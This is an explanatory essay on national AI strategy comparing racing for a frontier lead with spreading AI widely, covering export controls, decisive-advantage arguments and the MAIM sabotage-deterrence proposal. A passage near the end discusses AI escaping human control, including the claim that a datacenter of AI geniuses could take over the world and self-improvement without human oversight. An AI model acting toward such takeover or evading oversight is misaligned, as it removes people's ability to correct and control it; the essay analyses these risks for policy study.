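# National AI strategy: racing for a frontier lead or spreading AI widely

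## What the two views disagree about

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for using AI to serve its country's security, economy and public services. Any such plan depends on a view of how AI makes a country powerful, and governments and their advisers disagree about this. A government with the money and political attention for only one large effort could try to keep a rival state a year behind in building the most capable AI systems, mainly by denying the rival advanced chips and guarding its own companies' secrets. Or it could get its own hospitals, factories and ministries to make good use of existing models.

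The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. A *frontier lead* is the gap, in months or in capability, between the leading developer or country and the next. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in November 2026, so keeping China a full year behind would mean widening the gap. On the *lead-centric view*, national power from AI depends mainly on holding the frontier, while on the *diffusion-centric view* it depends mainly on how widely and how well a country uses AI. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, government and households until it is in productive use. It is the sum of many *adoptions*, each one person's or organisation's decision to use the technology.

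### Making and running a frontier model

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. Each layer transforms a set of numbers and passes the result to the next. Training sets the strength of the connections between the units. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and guesses the word, and the training program adjusts the connections to make the right word a little more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces the model's *weights*, or parameters. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

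AI performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow, a pattern known as scaling laws. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the frontier companies expect this pattern to continue. If it does, he writes, *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this. Either way, scaling makes a strategic good of *compute*, the computing power, mostly from AI chips, that developers use to train and run models. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip-cluster performance as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

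Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. A developer pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference grows with every user and every question. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, ties this difference to strategy. People who expect a sudden breakthrough want huge data centres for training, while people who expect gradual change, sector by sector, want smaller ones close to users. Inference also gets cheaper over time. Webster reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. So a country that waits can run models as capable as earlier frontier systems for a small fraction of the original price. This greatly helps a government that plans to spread AI widely, but it doesn't help one that needs the most advanced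 models before anyone else has them.

Developers also decide whether to release a model's weights. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that most of the top American models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights and sells access to the model. Many Chinese developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone with enough hardware can download, adapt and run. Keeping weights secret gives only partial protection, because a rival may steal them or use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. Chips are much harder to copy than files, so a government that wants to hold a rival back tends to use *export controls*, rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods or services abroad.

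### Three things people call winning

Officials often speak of an AI race but seldom say what would count as winning it. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes this remark as the bluntest statement of the idea. "Winning" can refer to at least three different achievements.

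The most familiar goal is to have the best model. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) uses the term "breakaway tech dominance" for the hope that the United States will master AI ahead of everyone else and thereby gain a general advantage over China in economics, culture and politics. Drexel thinks this is the default, often unspoken, ambition of many leaders in Washington, but doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to achieve it.

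A country can also win by using AI more than others do in its own firms, public services and armed forces. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimates that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. At those rates, China still had more users than the United States, about 150 million to 58 million. The estimates don't measure whether the use was productive.

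Another goal is to get other countries to build on one's own technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was referring to this goal when he said that "the metric is market share", as quoted in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). According to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", would count it as winning if American technology made up about 80 percent of global compute in five years. China pursues the same goal with a different strategy, which *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes as offering cheap, open-weight systems that spread easily. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The customer-service agent at Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on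 Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The word "diffusion" is confusing here because people use it for both domestic use and foreign sales. When Sacks said that diffusion "is how technology companies win", he was attacking a Biden-era rule on chip exports and meant selling American chips abroad. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, observes that much of the discussion concerns international diffusion and neglects domestic diffusion. The two kinds rest on different ideas of power. An American chip in a Brazilian data centre brings the United States revenue and some leverage, but most of the productivity gain goes to Brazil.

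The three aims can also conflict. A government that lets its companies sell chips freely may gain market share but lose some of its frontier lead, since a rival may get the chips. A company that publishes its model's weights gains foreign users but also gives the model to its competitors.

### Two claims about power

The lead-centric view rests on the claim that a lead in AI could compound. The state with the best systems could do things its rivals cannot, possibly including building even better systems. If AI does the research that produces better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, each advance helps produce the next, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of fading. In the extreme case, the leading state could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to prevail over all its rivals combined.

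Webster's "sprinters" think that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as human-level intelligence, is imminent, and that the first country to reach it will gain a lasting and probably permanent advantage. They would build data centres and power supply as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips and restrict China's access to them, and protect key staff and facilities from attack. Webster acknowledges that a full sprint could mean cutting or scrapping programmes for new fighter aircraft and submarines, and that if artificial general intelligence never came, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China consolidated its industrial strength.

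Someone who holds the lead-centric view, that a frontier lead could be decisive, may still oppose racing and conclude that states should deter one another from seeking a lead, or that everyone should slow down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society, and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology.

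People on the diffusion-centric side think of AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that, like electricity, improves many sectors and keeps getting better. They expect its benefits to come as firms and public offices learn to work differently, which takes years or decades. They think a country most needs *diffusion capacity*, the ability to spread a technology, which depends on skills, infrastructure and institutions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explained the difference between innovation capacity and diffusion capacity to the US Senate's intelligence committee. Ding (2023) argued in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that analysts who look only at innovation misjudge how strong a country is.

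Those who favour spreading AI widely conclude that a country can do well with models slightly behind the best. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) accept that a few milliseconds may decide the outcome in some military uses. But they argue that in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance, a model close to the frontier can bring large gains if organisations build it deeply into their work. They therefore recommend outside testing of AI systems, transparent rules, and help for workers displaced by AI, because a public that distrusts AI will not use it. Others who favour wide adoption place more emphasis on training, electricity grids or *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source.

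Analysts who agree on what makes a state powerful can still disagree about which state is ahead. In 2023, Ding assessed China's diffusion capacity and found the country "far from being a science and technology superpower". Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in deployment, and cite its industrial robots, its 18 fully automated port terminals and the spread of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to 260 hospitals. The assessments differ partly because of their dates, but more because of what they measure. Ding assessed the underlying ability to spread technologies, whereas Klaassen and McDonald mostly count things already installed.

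Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman name three questions that would settle the dispute between the two views, in an essay reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first is whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long while. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly or whether catching up is slow and expensive. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate and to sell more cheaply later. A strategy that puts the frontier first assumes, whether or not its supporters admit it, that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy.

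The diffusion-centric side also cares a great deal about how fast organisations can change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. Someone with that view can accept nearly every forecast about capabilities and still doubt that a short lead at the frontier would bring much benefit.

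Few people hold either view in pure form. Chan wants to keep export controls on the most advanced chips but wants most of the government's effort to go elsewhere. Webster recommends preparing for a long competition while staying ready to speed up. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races, including one to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the race metaphor because AI competition has no finish line, but they too think an American lead is worth having, much as a lead in any other industry is. For most governments, racing for the frontier is hardly an option. Segal notes that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies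 will matter at least as much as inventing it, which would clearly benefit them.

### How the dispute reached policy

The aim of keeping a lead entered American policy in the autumn of 2022. In a speech that September, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan named AI and other computing technologies as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Officials linked the new rules to Sullivan's wish to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), focused more on Chinese weapons, military decision-making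 and surveillance than on any race for the best model. That race became prominent in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence was near and that the United States had to get there first. A Biden memorandum followed in October, and CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) criticized it as staking most of the country's AI strategy on frontier models. In March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that rivals deter one another from bidding for dominance.

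Ding (2024) had meanwhile taken the opposite case to a wider audience in *The Innovation Fallacy*, and more replies followed from the spring of 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presented AI as a technology comparable to electricity or the internet. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", combined the language of a sprint with a promise that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) responded in September by proposing an "AI diffusion marathon". Two months later, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) complained in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* that Washington had plans for the technology but no comprehensive national strategy for the transition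 it would bring. By July 2026 the argument covered AI's harms as well as its benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposed judging countries by their gains from AI minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a well-prepared country could beat a faster one.

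## The case that a frontier lead can be decisive

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom says an actor has this advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025). For Bostrom, whether anyone gets that far ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, compared with the leading project's lead over the next. If the transition takes weeks and the next project is months behind, the leader finishes before any other project has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably finish at about the same time.

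Later writers turned this into an argument about countries. In their version, recursive self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability, which the leading country uses to gain military or economic dominance. Aschenbrenner makes the military case in the most detail. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a more hedged version and ties it to chip exports. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether a country could achieve dominance through economic growth alone.

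President Trump made a much looser claim at the United Nations, that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. In the same speech, he announced that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general, and said that America was far ahead of China (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The argument made by Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Davidson applies only to AI that can do research better than people can.

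### How months become a large gap

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research substantially, and that within one or two years a generation of models might build the next one by itself. Aschenbrenner similarly expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after human-level AI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

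Much AI research consists of finding ways to get more from the same chips. Amodei calls these "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Companies often find small ones, of about 1.2x, and occasionally one of 10x. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Automated researchers would look for such improvements around the clock. They would still need chips to run experiments, so the country with more compute should also find more improvements. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, concludes that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage".

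The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a lead of a given length provides. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival stays six months behind and that capability, measured as effective computing power, doubles every T months. The leader's capability is then 2^(6/T) times the rival's. If T is 12, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If T is 2, the leader is 8 times as capable.

Amodei's essay gives a rough idea of what these ratios mean in practice. He suggests that a tenfold increase in training spending may be the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill. In his made-up example, each tenfold increase raises the share of important coding tasks a model can solve by 20 percentage points. On that scale, a ratio of 1.4 is worth 3 points and a ratio of 8 is worth 18. He estimates a fourfold improvement each year, or a doubling every six months, so a six-month lead is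 worth a factor of 2, or 6 points.

In the same calculation, if the leader's progress levels off, the rival reaches the same level six months later and the ratio falls back to 1. The leader therefore has to use its lead while it lasts. Amodei raises the possibility, though he does not forecast it, that recursive self-improvement could also lengthen the lead, so that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

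### From better AI to military dominance

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers completing a century of military research in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that if AI improves fast enough, a few months might be enough.

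The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can outweigh numbers, but much weaker evidence that a lead gained quickly would do the same. The coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and training people to use them, whereas a country that designed such weapons in a year would still have to manufacture them and learn to fight with them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to deter an attack.

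Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, drones the size of mice could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He offers no engineering analysis to support these conjectures.

Amodei is more tentative. He worries that powerful AI might find ways to track and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a state could take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He grants that perhaps none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

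This makes Amodei's position much easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner has to show that superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear power, while Amodei only has to show that nobody can rule it out. The weaker claim also supports less, because an unknown chance of disaster is a good reason to take relatively modest precautions such as chip controls, but a poor reason to reorganise a whole country's defence around one technology.

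The size of the lead also matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million assigned to military strategy and 10 million to making drones. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. But three years is four to six times the American lead over China that Wang estimated in November 2026. So Amodei's comparison applies only if the lead grows a lot, or if progress speeds up so much that six months of it equals three years at today's pace.

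### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also dominate without fighting, by growing until every other economy is tiny in comparison. This doesn't happen under ordinary growth, because if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same.

Davidson thinks AI that could do all mental and physical work might make the economy's growth rate keep rising. Investment can't quickly produce more people, but it could produce more robots and more computers running AI. These would increase output, which would pay for still more robots and computers. In Davidson's simple model, output at time t is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster than smaller ones and its lead widens. Davidson acknowledges that most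 economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If other countries traded with one another and had the same technology, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow that of the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before the model works in its favour. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

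A second illustrative calculation shows how long this might take, using a fixed difference in growth rates instead of Davidson's accelerating one. Suppose a country produces 25 percent of world output and grows 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, compounding continuously. To reach 90 percent, its output must rise from a third of the rest of the world's to nine times as much. That 27-fold increase in the ratio takes ln(27)/0.2, or about 16 years. The country would pass 50 percent after five and a half years. With a growth advantage of only 2 points, reaching 90 percent would take about 165 years.

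Now suppose the rest of the world gets the same technology six months later and grows just as fast from then on. The leading country's share would rise from 25 percent to about 27 percent and stop there. So at steady growth rates, a head start of a few months adds very little to a country's share. To outgrow the world, a country would need growth that keeps accelerating, or it would have to spend years preventing others from copying its technology.

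Davidson thinks the most serious objection to his argument is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century largely by adopting technologies that other countries had already developed. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, American AI might tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's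 chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Davidson adds that a temporary economic lead could become permanent if a country used it to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so that country could keep its advantage even after others had caught up technologically. He isn't sure, though, that a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

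### What governments should do if this is right

Amodei mainly recommends denying China compute. In January 2025 he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to make. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He has since proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and withhold them from adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

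Aschenbrenner was less sure that chips were the bottleneck. In 2024 he thought China could probably make enough adequate chips within a few years, and that the largest data centres would depend more on electricity and construction. In a decade, China had added generating capacity about equal to the United States' total. If he was right, chip controls will delay China less than Amodei hopes. Later evidence on chips favours Amodei. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis finding that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

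Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want better security for model weights. Aschenbrenner considered this the most urgent task. He predicted that without better protection "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He also wanted the largest data centres built in the United States rather than in friendly dictatorships, and he wanted AI companies to work closely with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Amodei would legally require companies that develop advanced models to maintain strong security and have testers regularly try to break in.

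The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the first recommendation of its 2024 annual report to call on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence. It proposed multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. But the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, was secret. If Congress debated and funded a programme in public, rivals would learn what the United States was trying to do and have time to respond.

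Aschenbrenner and Amodei also see a lead as a way to make AI safer. Amodei wants democracies to use part of it to build powerful AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it's clear that America will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

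### Where the argument is weakest

A country that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of research in a single file, as Aschenbrenner himself stresses. He thinks that someone could explain the key ideas behind a frontier model in an hour-long call. He also thinks that a rival with a stolen automated researcher could start its own rapid improvement and even overtake the country it stole from. A rival may not need to steal anything. Davidson points out that one graph published with the announcement of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model also allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs.

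A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that theft gets harder as AI takes over the research, because eventually no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter also expects the leader's AI systems to be much better at stopping cyberattacks. But this only helps once AI does nearly all the research, and a rival could steal the models that matter before then. The argument also depends on the AI systems not leaking anything.

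If China stole a frontier model, the United States would lose its lead in model quality but could still run more copies. China would need chips to run the stolen model, and the number of copies it could run would depend on how many chips it had. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries had the same model, that could mean 11 automated American researchers for every Chinese one.

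Physical work could slow everything down. Even if AI designs a weapon in a day, people or machines still have to mine the materials, build the factory and test the result. Davidson estimates that soon after human-level AI, the world's stock of machines and factories could double in about a year, which is extremely fast by historical standards but slow compared with a six-month lead. He considers a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before competitors catch up with its AI. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson would bet against this happening right after human-level AI, though he later decided it was more plausible once AI had rapidly improved its own software.

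Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown frictions could slow progress, but he argues that a decisive advantage doesn't need anything "godlike", because superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had built a single robot factory. This is the best reply to the bottleneck problem, since software needs no new factories, but it's a much narrower claim than the one about the Gulf War. Disabling an army's computers for a week wouldn't in itself defeat the rival, which would rebuild its systems and could still have nuclear weapons under local control.

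Rivals would also react before the lead became decisive. They could stop selling essential goods to the leader, strike first, or sabotage its data centres. Davidson leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous", because everyone would know they had only a short time to act. He also doubts that a treaty could hold, since any country could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. He argues for a lead long enough for rivals to see they have lost and accept the deal.

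That answer would require China to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that was about to be able to destroy its nuclear forces. The more firmly Chinese leaders believed that an American lead would be decisive, the more reason they would have to act before the United States secured it. Amodei's coalition is a little more promising because he wants to give outsiders reasons to join well before anyone has won. But he would still withhold chips from China, so Chinese leaders might see little difference between the two approaches.

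The last problem is that the country that builds a superintelligence may not be able to control it. Amodei thinks that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The abilities that would make a lead decisive would also make losing control catastrophic, and the leading country would face that danger first. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic reply that a tight race would be worse. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous period for fear that China would overtake it, whereas with a two-year lead it could stop for six months to make its systems safer.

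This works only if more time would solve the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard self-improving AI would be to control. The reply also depends on having a long lead. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead that Wang estimated. The pause would be much easier to manage with the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure by 2028, but the country's leaders would still have to be willing to give up part of an advantage they had been told might be decisive.

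## Deterring a bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their strategy on the expectation that rivals would act before a lead became decisive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They agree with Aschenbrenner that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, but they think any major power would try to stop a rival from building it. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If any state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, and since every state expects this, none should try.

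### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence and China learns of it. If the project succeeds and the Americans keep control of the system, they could use it to disarm or coerce China. If they lose control, the system could harm everyone. China is in danger either way, whatever the Americans promise, so it has a reason to stop the project before it finishes. The United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

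Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI recursively improves itself with no people involved. Human oversight would be weakest then, so the risk of losing control would be high.

The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His airstrikes would enforce a treaty, but MAIM could start without one because its proponents think states can already cripple one another's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies' security is lax, and a powerful state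 could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### The ladder, and the rest of the strategy

The paper arranges possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could move up to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. At each step the rival gets a chance to back down.

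Several measures are meant to keep this from escalating. States would tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. They would also avoid protecting their AI facilities too heavily, so each country would have to leave some of its most valuable infrastructure open to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND doubts that the United States could do this even if it wanted to. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he notes that the American AI sector is big, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private firms.

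Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it's unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter defending the paper under their article replies that it is both, because states already have the means and motive for sabotage and should work to keep their projects mutually vulnerable as the technology changes.

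Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, though some diffusion-centric writers would put resilience first. The third, competitiveness, means strengthening the economy and the armed forces through AI, and the paper calls successful adoption "a determining factor in national strength". The paper therefore takes the lead-centric side on superintelligence and something close to the diffusion-centric side on the AI that comes before it. A government that followed all three parts would give up racing alone to superintelligence and compete on how well it used less advanced AI.

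### The rival's choice as an inequality

MAIM depends on a rival preferring sabotage to waiting. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project, left alone, produces superintelligence, and c the chance that its builders would control it. D is the rival's loss if they do control it, and X its loss if they don't. Sabotage costs K to carry out and brings retaliation with probability r, at a further loss of R. If sabotage is certain to work, it pays when

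p × [c × D + (1 − c) × X] > K + r × R

Suppose D is 60, X is 100 and c is 0.7, which are invented numbers on a scale where 100 is the rival's destruction. If the project succeeds, the rival's average loss is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72. With p at 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 36. A large cyberattack might bring the rival a loss of 2 and a 20 percent risk of retaliation that adds a loss of 50, for an expected loss of 12. Attacking has the smaller expected loss, so the rival attacks, and a builder who can do the same calculation should expect the attack.

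The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If p falls below one in six, the rival does better to wait. If the attack has only a probability s of stopping the project, the left-hand side becomes s × 36, and the attack is worthwhile only if s is above a third. A missile strike with a direct loss of 5 and a 60 percent risk of retaliation that causes a loss of 100 would have an expected loss of 65. That is more than 36, so the strike wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were sure to work. Covert sabotage might have a direct loss of 1 and a 5 percent risk of retaliation that causes a loss of 50, for an expected loss of 3.5. It would be worthwhile even with s at 0.2, because 0.2 × 36 is 7.2.

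On these numbers, the rival would choose weak attacks and avoid the ones most likely to succeed. David Abecassis describes something similar in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other in secret, but both keep advancing, only more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, but he has yet to see any attack in these games, including missile strikes, halt AI development.

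In the same volume as Mueller's chapter, James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't undo nuclear deterrence, because submarines, mobile launchers and decoys will still let a nuclear state strike back. If he is right, D is much smaller. Cutting it to 10 lowers the expected loss from waiting to 18.5, still more than the loss of 12 from the cyberattack. So fear of losing control could justify sabotage even for a government that didn't believe a lead would be decisive.

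### Seeing a project from outside

A rival has to estimate p from a distance, usually in secret and perhaps in a hurry. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data leave much less visible evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used far less computing infrastructure than American developers for its R1 model, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 surprised them.

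Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act until too late. A state trying to avoid sabotage would also have strong reason to understate its progress. And spies who learned enough about a project to judge its danger might also be able to copy it.

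Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That's true, since states would spy on and fear one another anyway. But a declared policy of attacking based on an estimate makes a bad estimate more dangerous, so Hendrycks and Khoja also need to show that MAIM would improve the estimates. They think it would, because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections they'd otherwise refuse.

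Abecassis calls this deterrence circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it see. The only way out he finds is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail. The problem is less severe than he suggests, because states can start with ordinary espionage and use what they learn to bargain for inspections. It would still be hard to solve for a project that was both secret and moving fast.

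Speed creates another problem for MAIM. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could finish too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. MAIM can work only if progress is fast enough to make a lead frightening but slow enough for a foreign government to notice, agree on what it has seen and act. Months might be long enough, but faster AI research would give a rival more reason to fear and less time to check.

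### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger in a missile launch, whereas AI companies hand over research to their models gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step is big enough to go to war over. Abecassis adds that a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming for it. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too, and developers often find unforeseen ways to improve a model after training.

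Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

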